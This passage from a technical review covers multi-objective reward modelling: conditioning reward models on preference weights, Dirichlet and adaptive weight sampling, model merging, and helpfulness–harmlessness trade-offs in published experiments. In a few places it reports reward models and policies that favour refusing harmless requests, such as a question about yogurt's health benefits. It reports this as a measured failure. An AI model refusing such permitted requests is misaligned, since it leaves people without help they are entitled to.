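where θ₀ is the original matrix, which stays frozen, and c is a constant. The B matrices are tall and narrow, the A matrices are short and wide, and the W matrices between them are only 4 by 4, so there is little to train. The first product is the same for every weight vector and can learn what the dimensions have in common. The second depends on the weights, because a linear layer converts w into the 16 entries of W₂.

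Since that layer is linear and the weights sum to one, the parameters at (0.5, 0.5) are exactly the average of those at (1, 0) and (0, 1). PARM is therefore a kind of parameter averaging, but unlike merging finished models, it also optimises the points in between during training.

At each training step, the algorithm draws a weight vector from the simplex (the paper does not name a distribution) and computes θ(w). It then takes a batch of preference pairs for each dimension, calculates a Bradley–Terry loss for each batch, and minimises

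Σₖ wₖ lossₖ(θ(w))

The weight vector sets both the model's parameters and the importance of each loss. Each dimension can have its own dataset, so no answer needs ratings on every dimension.

### What PARM gains over separate reward models

PARM scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities that a trained language model gives to the answer's tokens (words or word fragments). It can therefore guide another language model as it writes, by raising the probability of high-scoring tokens. GenARM, the earlier method PARM builds on, trains one such reward model per dimension and takes a weighted sum of their outputs.

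*PARM* compares the two methods by scoring their answers with other reward models. Hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that a method's results equal or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. It is larger when the results are better and more varied. The mean inner product is the weighted score of the answers produced for each weight vector, averaged over the vectors tested. It falls when a method produces good answers for the wrong weights.

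| Guided model | Dimensions | Hypervolume, GenARM | Hypervolume, PARM | Inner product, GenARM | Inner product, PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 2 | 99.34 | 113.38 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| Alpaca 65B | 2 | 114.76 | 121.73 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 3 | 44.38 | 82.12 | 0.93 | 1.42 |

The two Alpaca experiments use helpfulness and harmlessness, with 8,000 training examples and reward models of 7 billion parameters. The third experiment adds humour and uses reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. In that experiment, PARM has a third as many trainable parameters as GenARM and takes 39 seconds to produce 512 tokens, while GenARM takes 48. The time saving is only about a fifth because the guided model has to run either way.

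PARM wins every comparison, but the cause is less certain. In the Alpaca experiments, PARM was trained for two epochs (passes through the data) and each GenARM model for one. In the third experiment both had one epoch, and the difference in hypervolume was larger still, so extra training can't be the whole explanation. Differences in output scale may also contribute, because GenARM adds the outputs of separately trained models without standardising them. In the third experiment, 30 of the 36 weight vectors give at least one dimension no weight, so it mostly tests the edges of the triangle.

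An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method at a time, gives cleaner evidence about the formula. On Alpaca 7B, hypervolume fell from 113.38 to 104.42 without the shared product and to 101.81 with Panacea's way of inserting the weights, with about the same number of parameters. The mean inner product fell from 2.59 to 2.38 and 1.62, respectively. How the weights enter the network evidently matters, at least for guiding text generation. These comparisons do not measure pairwise accuracy or vary how the weights are sampled during training.

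### Sampling from the corners, the centre or everywhere

If a developer knows that only one weight vector will ever be used, training on that vector is enough. Conditioning is worthwhile when users will want different trade-offs, or when the developer wants to choose the weights later. Training then has to cover a range of vectors, and the usual way to spread them is a Dirichlet distribution. In its symmetric form, the probability density of a weight vector is proportional to

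w₁^(α−1) × w₂^(α−1) × … × w_K^(α−1)

When the concentration α is 1, sampling is uniform. Below 1, most draws fall near the corners and edges, and above 1 they gather around the centre. As α approaches 0, each example puts all its weight on one randomly chosen dimension. As α grows without limit, each example's weights become equal across dimensions. With two dimensions, the three settings that Lee, Cho and Park tested work out as follows:

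| Concentration α | Draws in which one weight is below 0.1 | Draws in which both weights are between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Uniform sampling reaches the corners, where one dimension has nearly all the weight, less often as the number of dimensions grows. The chance that some dimension has more than 90% of the weight is 20% with two dimensions, 3% with three and 0.05% with five, so a model conditioned on five dimensions would hardly ever train near a corner. According to Lee, Cho and Park, Panacea samples uniformly but gives the corners extra probability. CLP uses plain uniform sampling.

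The best concentration depends on the objectives. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained policies that receive the weights in the prompt. During training, the policy writes two answers, reward models score both, and the one with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred answer. When the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness, a low concentration produced a policy that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, while a higher concentration made the policy easier to steer. For summaries of Reddit posts, with rewards for overall quality and factual support, a high concentration made the policy write similar summaries at every weight. The best concentrations were 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second.

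Lee, Cho and Park found a similar reversal in October 2026, using Llama 2 7B policies and a different training algorithm. They compared concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5 on two pairs of objectives from the same dataset. A concentration of 5 worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the policy's range of trade-offs collapsed. Sampling towards the corners restored much of that range.

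The strength of the conflict between objectives may explain the pattern. On answers from a policy trained for neither objective, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models ranked the two answers the same way in only 26% of pairs. The figure was 38% for humour and helpfulness, and 44% for summary quality and faithfulness, not far from the 50% expected by chance. Under strong conflict, a policy may learn the two extremes easily and need training on the weights in between. Under weaker conflict, similar answers do fairly well at most weights, and only extreme weights push the policy to change its answers. Both kinds of collapse that Gupta and colleagues describe fit this account, but three pairs of objectives are too few to establish it.

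All these comparisons concern policies. A similar choice arises when training a conditioned reward model, but such a model may be less sensitive to the concentration because it only scores the answers it is given and does not have to discover new ones. A developer can easily check by measuring accuracy separately near the corners and near the centre, then sample more weight vectors from whichever region is less accurate.

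### Adapting the distribution during training

Lee, Cho and Park automate that correction for policies. Their method, MAESTRO, starts by sampling weight vectors uniformly, then shifts the Dirichlet distribution towards those on which the policy scores badly. They call this adversarial because the policy is updated to raise its weighted score, while the sampling distribution is updated to lower it.

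Each dimension has its own concentration αᵢ, so the distribution can lean towards one objective as well as towards the corners or the centre. In each round, the method draws eight weight vectors, has the policy write an answer for each, and computes the weighted scores R. It then calculates

gᵢ = average of (R − R̄)(log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ])

and multiplies αᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), where R̄ is the average score and η sets the step size. If answers score below average when wᵢ is unusually large, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ rises, so later draws give dimension i more weight. The policy then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution. Limits on each αᵢ stop the distribution from shrinking to a single point.

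For this step only, the method replaces each reward with a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how the answer compares with others in the batch, so that a reward with a wide range doesn't dominate this search. Min–max scaling gave similar results but requires knowing each reward's range in advance.

On both pairs of objectives, the adaptive distribution matched or beat all three fixed concentrations. Lee, Cho and Park plot this comparison without summary numbers, but they give numbers for comparisons with other methods, averaged over five training runs on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful prompts. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 10.59, against 9.48 for the best competing method and 7.72 for Panacea. At each method's worst weight vector, the weighted score was 0.76, against 0.41 and 0.32. For humour and helpfulness, hypervolume was 8.87, against 6.98 and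 4.46. MAESTRO still led when they scored the answers with reward models not used in training.

These larger comparisons do not show the effect of sampling alone, since the competing methods also differ in how they use the weights and how they train. On summaries, where the two rewards conflict little, MAESTRO's advantage disappeared. Its hypervolume was 1.48 and the runner-up's was 1.47, a difference well within the variation between runs. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries at every weight.

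Training the conditioned policy took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for training a separate policy at each of eleven weight vectors, or about 9.3 per policy. One conditioned policy therefore took roughly as much compute as a policy for one fixed trade-off. Most of the saving comes from conditioning, so a fixed Dirichlet distribution would keep it and also avoid generating the extra answers needed to update the sampling. However, a developer who wants to try three concentrations has to do three training runs.

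A weakness of the method is that a low score does not always mean poor training. Suppose the only good answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two objectives. The best possible weighted score is then 1 when all the weight is on one objective and 0.5 when the weights are equal. Even a perfect policy would score worst at equal weights, so the method would keep sampling there with nothing left to learn. Comparing each score with the best achievable at that weight would avoid this, but finding that best score requires the separate training runs that conditioning is meant to replace.

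A conditioned model may also underuse its weight input. Lee, Cho and Park calculate that if a policy ignores the weights, each of K rewards has only 1/K of its normal influence relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting point. Reducing the penalty by that factor improved their results, which suggests that the policy was only partly using the weights. However, they also let the policy move further from its starting point in those runs, which may itself have helped. A reward model needs to be checked for the same problem. If changing its weight vector hardly ever changes a ranking, it has learned something close to the unconditioned model, and the choice of sampling distribution has made little difference.

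### Evenly spaced weights and redundant weights

Evenly spaced weight vectors do not produce evenly spaced trade-offs. For example, suppose a policy chooses between a helpful answer scoring (1, 0) and a harmless one scoring (0, 1), with a penalty of strength β = 0.1 for moving away from a 50/50 choice. With weight λ on helpfulness, the best policy gives the helpful answer with probability σ((2λ − 1) / β). This probability is 2% at λ = 0.3, 12% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.6. Of eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, eight produce a policy that gives the same answer at least 98% of the time. To give the helpful answer 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, λ has to be 0.445, 0.5 and 0.555.

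Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, describe this as a difference in speed along the Pareto front. If f(λ) is the pair of results at weight λ, the speed is the length of its derivative, v(λ) = ‖f′(λ)‖. For a policy that chooses among fixed answers, they derive

v(λ) = (1/β) √(λ² + (1 − λ)²) × Var(R₁ − R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two rewards and the variance is over the answers that the policy gives. The results move fastest while the policy still divides its choices between answers that favour different objectives. Once it has settled on one kind, further changes in λ do little.

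Integrating the speed from 0 to λ gives the distance travelled along the front. Dividing this by the total distance gives a function Φ(λ) that rises from 0 to 1, and the weights Φ⁻¹(0), Φ⁻¹(1/N), …, Φ⁻¹(1) produce evenly spaced results. Φ is usually unknown, so SURF starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a policy at each for a while, and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It then adjusts the weights to even out these distances and continues training.

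Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on Reddit summaries, using six policies of half a billion parameters and rewards for quality and faithfulness. For the same amount of training, the largest gap between neighbouring results was 5.9 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 2.9 times with SURF. The SURF ratio is noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.35 across batches of 64 prompts, but the standard deviation of the gaps relative to their mean also fell, from 0.65 to 0.30. Hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03. SURF needs a separate policy for each weight. For a single conditioned model, a developer could use Φ to sample weights more often where the results change quickly, an extension that Jiang and colleagues suggest for simpler choice problems.

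A reward model's results change at the values of λ where pairs flip. If the flip points of most disputed pairs lie between λ = 0.4 and 0.6, two weights in that range can give noticeably different rankings, while 0.1 and 0.2 give nearly the same one. With whole-number ratings from 0 to 4, the lead a and the deficit b are each between 1 and 4, so the flip point b / (a + b) can take only 11 values, from 1/5 to 4/5. All values of λ between two neighbouring flip points give the same labels. Training on (0.81, 0.19) is therefore identical to training on (0.99, 0.01), because in both cases the first dimension decides and the second only breaks ties.

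In September 2026, Zhao, He and colleagues measured this redundancy in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They were training a model to reconstruct a text from another network's internal activity. Their reward combined how well the reconstruction preserved the text's gist, its details, and its names and numbers. For each of 30,000 inputs, they generated eight reconstructions and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. When they raised the weight on names and numbers from 0.2 to 0.3 and split the rest equally between gist and details, the pair stayed the same for 97.8% of inputs.

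Larger changes had much more effect. Equal weights on gist and details gave the same pair as gist alone for only 60.2% of inputs, and the same pair as names and numbers alone for 14.2%. These percentages exclude inputs for which either reward failed to produce a pair with a clear enough margin. Two random choices would agree about 2% of the time. The percentages don't show which pairs train a better model. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a fine sweep over nearby weights was largely redundant and trained on only seven widely different settings. Before training, a developer can build the pairs for each candidate weighting and count how many differ to find out which weightings are worth a run.

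## Merging separately trained models

A developer can train one model per dimension, with parameters θₖ, and run the weighted average Σₖ wₖ θₖ as a single model, instead of training across many weight vectors as PARM and MAESTRO do. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for policies trained on different rewards. The merged model is no larger than each of the originals, and changing the weights only requires recomputing the average. Averaging the models' scores instead requires keeping all the models in memory and running each one on every answer.

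### When the two averages agree

The two methods agree for linear heads on a shared frozen network, because head k computes vₖ · h from the network's internal representation h, and

Σₖ wₖ (vₖ · h) = (Σₖ wₖ vₖ) · h

Once fine-tuning changes the deeper layers, the merged model's score no longer equals the average of the separate models' scores, because parameters in different layers multiply each other. For example, consider a two-layer network that computes a × b × x. If one model has a = b = 2 and another has a = b = −2, both give a score of 4x, so their average score is also 4x. But the averaged parameters are both zero, so the merged model scores every answer 0.

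At equal weights, the gap between the two averages in this network is (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)x / 4, which shrinks quickly as the models get closer. If both start from a = b = 2 and fine-tuning moves one to (2.1, 2) and the other to (2, 2.1), averaging their scores gives 4.2x, while the merged model gives 4.2025x. Rame and colleagues derive the general rule that the gap is proportional to the squared distance between the models' parameters when the models stay close.

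Merging therefore relies on a shared starting point. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network usually stay close enough that every model on the straight line between them also works well, a property called linear mode connectivity. For policies, the condition is that the merged model does at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the separate models' results:

Rₖ(Σᵢ wᵢ θᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ Rₖ(θᵢ)

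This has been observed in experiments, but no theory fully guarantees it. It fails for networks trained from scratch, but in two of Rame and colleagues' tasks it still held when they doubled the training time. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports a similar result for value models, which steer a language model as it generates text. Guiding generation with one merged value model worked almost as well as combining the outputs of several.

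### Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups

Rame and colleagues trained a LLaMA policy with 7 billion parameters to summarise text, once with a reward for completeness and once with a reward for factual accuracy. They merged the two policies at weights from 0 to 1 and compared them with policies trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards. They scored each method by the area between its results and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while direct training scored 0.340 and 1.186. Merging the policies from two training runs therefore did about as well as training a separate policy for every set of weights.

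Merging did worse when the rewards conflicted strongly. In an image-generation experiment by Rame and colleagues, merging beat direct training with two rewards for visual appeal. When they added a third reward for images that a detector classified as safe, direct training on all three did better. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so the safety reward conflicted with the other two. The researchers expect policies trained on opposed rewards to end up with weights that are further apart, which makes interpolating between them less reliable.

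Even a reliable line may miss the best model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward, r₁, is highest at (1, 1) and the second, r₂, at (3, −1). Averaging these points gives (2, 0), where the equally weighted reward is −3.5. That reward peaks at −2.6, at (2, −0.6), where y is closer to r₂'s best value because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁. Merging cannot make this adjustment because it uses the same proportions for every parameter. Even the best point on the line between the two optima reaches only −2.86. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) treats this as a general restriction, since merging can only reach combinations of the separate parameter changes and may exclude better models.

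Xie and colleagues instead train each ingredient on a mixture of rewards. In the example, one ingredient uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and the other uses 0.6 and 0.4. Their optima are about (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45), which average to (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point. Each ingredient already reflects how sensitive both rewards are to each parameter, and the ingredients are closer together before merging.

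The merging proportions then have to change as well. For n rewards, each ingredient gives its main reward a share β and splits the rest equally among the others. If the columns of a matrix B list these mixtures, the proportions for a desired weight vector w are

λ = B⁻¹w

With two rewards and β = 0.8, a request for (0.9, 0.1) gives proportions of about 1.17 and −0.17. The second proportion is negative, so the merged model lies beyond the first ingredient, on the side away from the second. Xie and colleagues also tried using w itself as the proportions. This did worse than Rewarded Soups on one of three pairs of rewards and only slightly better on the other two, presumably because it never reaches a more extreme trade-off than the ingredients' own.

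Bone Soups achieved a higher hypervolume (larger is better) than Rewarded Soups, with 1.24 against 1.06 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 0.86 against 0.82 for completeness and relevance. With three rewards for long answers, Bone Soups beat direct training, which beat Rewarded Soups. Part of the gain may come from an extra step that moves the merged policy further from its starting point, since this step improved the results for helpfulness and harmlessness. Eight randomly chosen sets of mixtures also beat Rewarded Soups on all three pairs of rewards in the question-answering task, so the benefit does not depend on one carefully chosen β.

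Mixed training also made the individual runs more stable. A policy trained only on factuality drifted quickly from its starting point and triggered early stopping, whereas policies trained mainly on factuality, with some weight on other rewards, ended up more factual. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) similarly trains each model on a mixture that favours its own domain, so that the changes are compatible before merging. With mixed training, however, each model has to be trained on all the rewards, so adding a reward later means retraining every model.

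### LexReward: merging reward models for different qualities

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) merged the reward models themselves. They trained three models on Chinese legal answers, each starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 network. One scores style, one scores legal content (people, facts, statutes and decisions), and one scores the chain of reasoning. To build the training pairs, they had five language models answer each question and ranked the answers using a rubric for the relevant dimension.

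To merge the models, Cai and colleagues used task arithmetic, which works with the changes that fine-tuning makes. If θ₀ is the starting network, the change for dimension k is τₖ = θₖ − θ₀, and the merged model is

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σₖ cₖ τₖ

When the coefficients cₖ sum to one, this is ordinary parameter averaging. Cai and colleagues set every coefficient to 1, adding the three changes in full. If the changes are perpendicular and equally long, the merged model is 1.73 times as far from the starting model as each separate model is, whereas an average would be 0.58 times as far. *MAP* (2024), a study of how to choose the coefficients, calls them essential to a merged model's performance. *LexReward* leaves open which coefficients are best.

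The changes were added in full because they barely overlapped. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.03 on average and never above 0.14. This is weaker evidence of compatibility than it may seem, because random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular changes can still affect the same score. For example, if a score is the sum of two parameters, changing either one changes the score.

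| Dimension | Measure | No reward model | Separate model | Merged model | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Pairwise accuracy, % | 50.00 | 81.75 | 69.75 | 62% |
| Legal content | Task score of the chosen answer | 49.63 | 66.32 | 65.77 | 97% |
| Reasoning | Task score of the chosen answer | 45.41 | 50.46 | 46.84 | 28% |

The style result is a pairwise accuracy. For legal content and reasoning, the reward model picked one of five answers and a benchmark scored its choice. The column without a reward model shows the accuracy of random guessing for style and the average score of the five answers for the other two dimensions. Merging kept nearly all the gain on legal content but lost 12 points of accuracy on style and most of the gain on reasoning.

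Interference between the parameter changes is only one possible cause. The merged model gives each answer a single score that reflects all three qualities, so it should sometimes score a better-reasoned answer above a better-written one, which the style test counts as an error. Adding up the three separate models' scores would cause the same kind of error without any merging. Cai and colleagues do not report that comparison, so the loss due to merging itself is unknown. The three models' scores may also differ in spread, in which case the legal-content model could dominate the total even with equal coefficients.

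Either way, the practical result is discouraging, because Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model of the same size trained on far more data, beat the merged model on all three tests, scoring 78.50, 68.04 and 50.19.

### WARM: averaging models trained on the same preferences

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) also averaged reward models, but to make a single judgement more reliable. They trained several models on the same preferences between summaries, varying the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. All the models were trained for the same goal, so the differences between them were mostly noise.

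To test robustness, the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels. The merged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than averaging the models' scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries from new sources. The differences in accuracy were small, about a percentage point or less in the comparison of two models. The effect on policies was larger. A policy trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. The language model that had labelled the training pairs also judged these comparisons, so the result shows better agreement with that model, not necessarily with people.

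Ramé and colleagues explain the robustness with a simplified two-layer network. If a share p of the models learns a pattern, averaging their scores gives that pattern an influence of p. Averaging their parameters gives it an influence of p², because the averaging scales the pattern by p in each layer. A pattern that every model learns keeps its full influence under both methods, while one that only one model in ten learns has an influence of 0.1 with score averaging and 0.01 with parameter averaging.

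The same mechanism is a drawback when each model has learned a different dimension. The developer may want to keep a pattern that only one of three models learned, but averaging parameters reduces its influence to 1/9, compared with 1/3 for averaging scores. Adding the parameter changes in full, as *LexReward* does, would keep its influence at 1 in this simplified network. But a pattern that all three models learned, such as a preference for long answers, would then have an influence of 9, compared with 3 if the developer added the scores. *WARM* is therefore not evidence that merging different dimensions works. Ramé and colleagues mention that use only as a possible extension, and they warn that if every model relies on length, the average probably will too.

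### When to merge, and how to spot failure

Merging is most useful when the training data cannot be pooled, such as when two organisations hold private preference data, or when a developer wants to add a new dimension after the other models are finished. In the second case, the developer trains one more model from the same starting network and adds it to the average. *DogeRM* (2024) adds a skill in this way by merging a reward model with a language model trained on mathematics, and reports a 30% improvement on RewardBench's mathematics questions. Merging is also convenient when the models already exist. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an equal average of two finished image models, only one of which had extra rewards to discourage reward hacking.

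Merging saves the most compute when the alternative is training a model for every weight vector. A model conditioned on the preference weights also covers all of them in one training run, so merging has no clear advantage over it if the data are available together. When a developer has only a few answers to score, running the separate reward models and combining their scores avoids the risks of merging.

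A sweep over the weights shows whether a merge has worked. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) reports a sweep between two image models, one trained to follow prompts and one to draw legible text. As the first model's share increased from 0 to 0.5, the prompt-following score rose steadily from 0.68 to 0.82, while the text score fell from 0.934 to 0.838. For reward models, the developer can measure pairwise accuracy at each step on the same test set. If the separate models get 80% and 70%, connectivity requires at least 75% halfway between them. A result of 72% falls short of that, and 65% is a clear sign of failure because it is lower than either model's score.

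Averaging the models' scores, without merging their parameters, can also produce such a dip. Suppose the first model ranks one pair correctly by a margin of 1 and another wrongly by 3, while the second model does the reverse. Each model gets half the pairs right, but their averaged scores get both wrong. The developer should therefore compare the merged model with the averaged scores at the same weights. If only the merged model dips, the parameters are incompatible, and the developer can try training another model on equal weights and merging it with the existing ones. Rame and colleagues did this with image-captioning policies and improved the trade-offs between the two original rewards.

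## Does training on several dimensions beat training on one?

Using several dimensions can help even when people care about only one quality, because averaging cancels errors. Say that K heads all measure the same quality, that the better of two answers leads by q, and that each head's estimate of this lead has an independent error with variance v. The average of the heads still shows a lead of q, but its error variance is only v / K. If the errors of any two heads have correlation ρ, the variance is

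v × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

For normally distributed errors, the average ranks the pair correctly with probability Φ(q / SD), where SD is the square root of this variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a lead of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2, the results are:

| Heads averaged | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
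| 2 | 76% | 72% |
| 4 | 84% | 74% |
| 10 | 94% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 76% |

The last column is probably more realistic. Heads usually share a network and often learn from the same rater, so they may make the same errors, which averaging can't remove. For example, a rater may give a confident, well-formatted answer high marks on everything.

Psychologists knew that equal weights can predict well long before reward models existed. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared ways of weighting test scores, grades and other predictors. Equal weights on ten standardised variables predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for cross-validated regression weights. Equal weights on three variables also predicted faculty ratings of 111 students better than regression did, with correlations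 of 0.48 and 0.38. Regression did better on a larger sample of 861 psychiatric patients with 11 test scores, where its correlation was 0.46 and that of equal weights was 0.34.

According to Dawes, regression needs as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor before it does better than equal weights on new data. The REMOR peer-review study had 130 samples for nine measures, or about 14 per measure. Developers with thousands of preference pairs are in a much better position to fit weights.

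Dawes also gives a short proof that equal weights beat the average predictor. Let rₖ be the correlation of head k's standardised score with overall preference, and r̄ the average correlation between heads. The correlation of the equally weighted total with overall preference is

Σₖ rₖ / √(K + K(K − 1)r̄)

Since r̄ is at most 1, the denominator is at most K. For heads that correlate positively with preference, the total's correlation is therefore never below the average rₖ, but it can be below the best rₖ. For example, two heads that are uncorrelated with each other and have correlations of 0.6 and 0.1 with preference give a total with a correlation of 0.49. This is higher than the average of 0.35 from picking a head at random, but lower than the 0.6 from using the better head alone. Whether several dimensions beat one can therefore depend on whether "one" means a typical dimension or the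 best.

### Unreliable heads and real conflict

Equal weights waste information when some heads are much noisier than others. If two heads have independent errors with standard deviations of 2 and 4, their average ranks the pair above correctly 67% of the time, compared with 69% for the better head alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2, in inverse proportion to the error variances, give 71%, so the noisier head still helps if its weight is small. When two heads have independent errors, equal weights beat the better head alone only if the noisier head's standard deviation is less than √3 (about 1.73) times the better head's.

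The averaging argument holds only if all the heads measure the same thing, so it does not cover conflicts between dimensions. If one answer is more helpful but less harmless than another, a helpfulness test and a harmlessness test will rank the two in opposite orders, and reducing noise cannot make a single ranking satisfy both.

The choice of weights also matters more when the dimensions conflict. Dawes notes that if two standardised scores X and Y are uncorrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so doubling either weight gives similar rankings. The same calculation gives 0.93 when X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, but only 0.50 when their correlation is −0.5. At −0.8, the two totals are uncorrelated.

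Equal weights can still be a reasonable compromise. Dawes describes a 1970s dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The city adopted the bullet they found, which had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury. But because it was better on both counts, many other weights would also have led to an improvement. The two kinds of risk were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect counted one dimension twice.

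A head can also be consistently wrong about its own dimension. Lee, Cho and Park found that a harmlessness reward model trained on Anthropic's public preference data, HH-RLHF, rewarded policies for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness model, held out from training, penalised the same refusals. When they put most of the weight on harmlessness, the held-out models scored the policies lower on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is correct.

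### Helpful and harmless data in one model

Experiments can compare a mixed model with a specialist on the specialist's own dimension, on another dimension or on overall preference, and the winner often depends on which is used. A specialist has a natural advantage on its own dimension and a disadvantage on others, so which model wins on a single dimension matters less than the size of the difference and how each model performs on tests that require two qualities at once.

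As of 2026, very few published experiments compare reward models trained on single dimensions with reward models trained on mixtures. New models often use one fixed weighting. For example, *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) takes the plain average of its five heads' scores. This makes the total easy to explain but does not test whether equal weights are more accurate than unequal ones.

The most detailed experiment is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic researchers trained reward models on mixtures ranging from entirely helpfulness data to entirely harmlessness data, in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below the 50% expected by chance on the other kind, so they had learned something close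 to the opposite of the other preference. This makes sense if helpfulness training favours answers that engage with the request, while harmlessness training favours refusals.

Mixtures did much better on the average of the two tests. For the larger models, average accuracy rose steeply as soon as the training data included some of each kind, then stayed nearly flat across the intermediate mixtures. Smaller models had a more distinct peak in the middle. The researchers also trained on all the data and varied the weight on the harmlessness loss:

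total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest.

The researchers suggest that a large model may first identify the kind of request and then apply the appropriate standard. That is closer to ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights than to a fixed weighted sum. Each pair has a label for only one dimension, and the two datasets contain different kinds of prompts, so a model can fit both without learning how to weigh helpfulness against harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on both kinds of data, but it provides little evidence about whether equal weights are right when both qualities matter for the same pair.

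Not every combination creates a conflict. When the researchers mixed the helpful and harmless data with comparisons of summaries, large models did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, using six small networks from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Each network had three versions, trained on the helpful data, the harmless data or both, and each version was repeated with three random seeds. The mixed models saw all the data that the single-dimension models saw, so if they score lower on either dimension, the cause can't be fewer relevant examples.

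The first two columns of results below are simple averages of the accuracies that Tanwar and Atanasova report for each task. Chance accuracy is 50% on some tasks and lower on others, so these averages are useful only for comparing the models. XSTest contains dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, which it should answer.

| Training data | 17 helpfulness tasks | 8 safety tasks | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer | Average of the two XSTest scores |
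|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 51.3 | 30.5 | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
| Harmless only | 43.9 | 70.8 | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52.2 |
| Both | 50.3 | 60.6 | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75.0 |

The mixed models scored only about one point below the helpful specialists on helpfulness tasks, but about ten points below the harmless specialists on safety tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed models often do worse than specialists because the two goals interfere with each other.

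That is true of many individual tasks, but XSTest shows the problem with judging each task separately. The harmless specialists almost always preferred refusals and the helpful specialists almost always preferred answers, so each did well on one half of the test and very badly on the other. Only the mixed models could distinguish, to a useful degree, requests that should be refused from requests that should be answered. The pattern was the same on a second pair of safety tasks, from the RM-Bench benchmark, where the helpful specialists averaged 50.0, the harmless specialists 54.5 and the mixed models 70.9. Comparing a mixed model with the better specialist on each task assumes that someone already knows which specialist to use.

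The same caution applies to what Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioural retention. Of the test items that at least one specialist ranks correctly, this is the share that the mixed model also ranks correctly. When the specialists always prefer opposite answers, one of them is right on every pair, so retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. The averages of 0.62 on safety tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks therefore don't necessarily mean a large loss.

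On four adversarial tests of helpfulness from LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, the harmless specialists scored 64% to 74% and the helpful specialists 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes models more robust to deceptive answers. A simpler explanation is that the harmless specialists often prefer the answer that looks less helpful, which is the correct choice in these tests. They scored only 18% and 16% on two ordinary sets from AlpacaEval, where the helpful specialists scored 87% and 96%.

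Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the interference inside the networks. They identified the neurons most active in each specialist and found that the two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models reduced accuracy by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons in only one specialist's set reduced it by at most 1.2 points. There are about twice as many shared neurons as neurons unique to either set, but that alone does not explain such a large difference.

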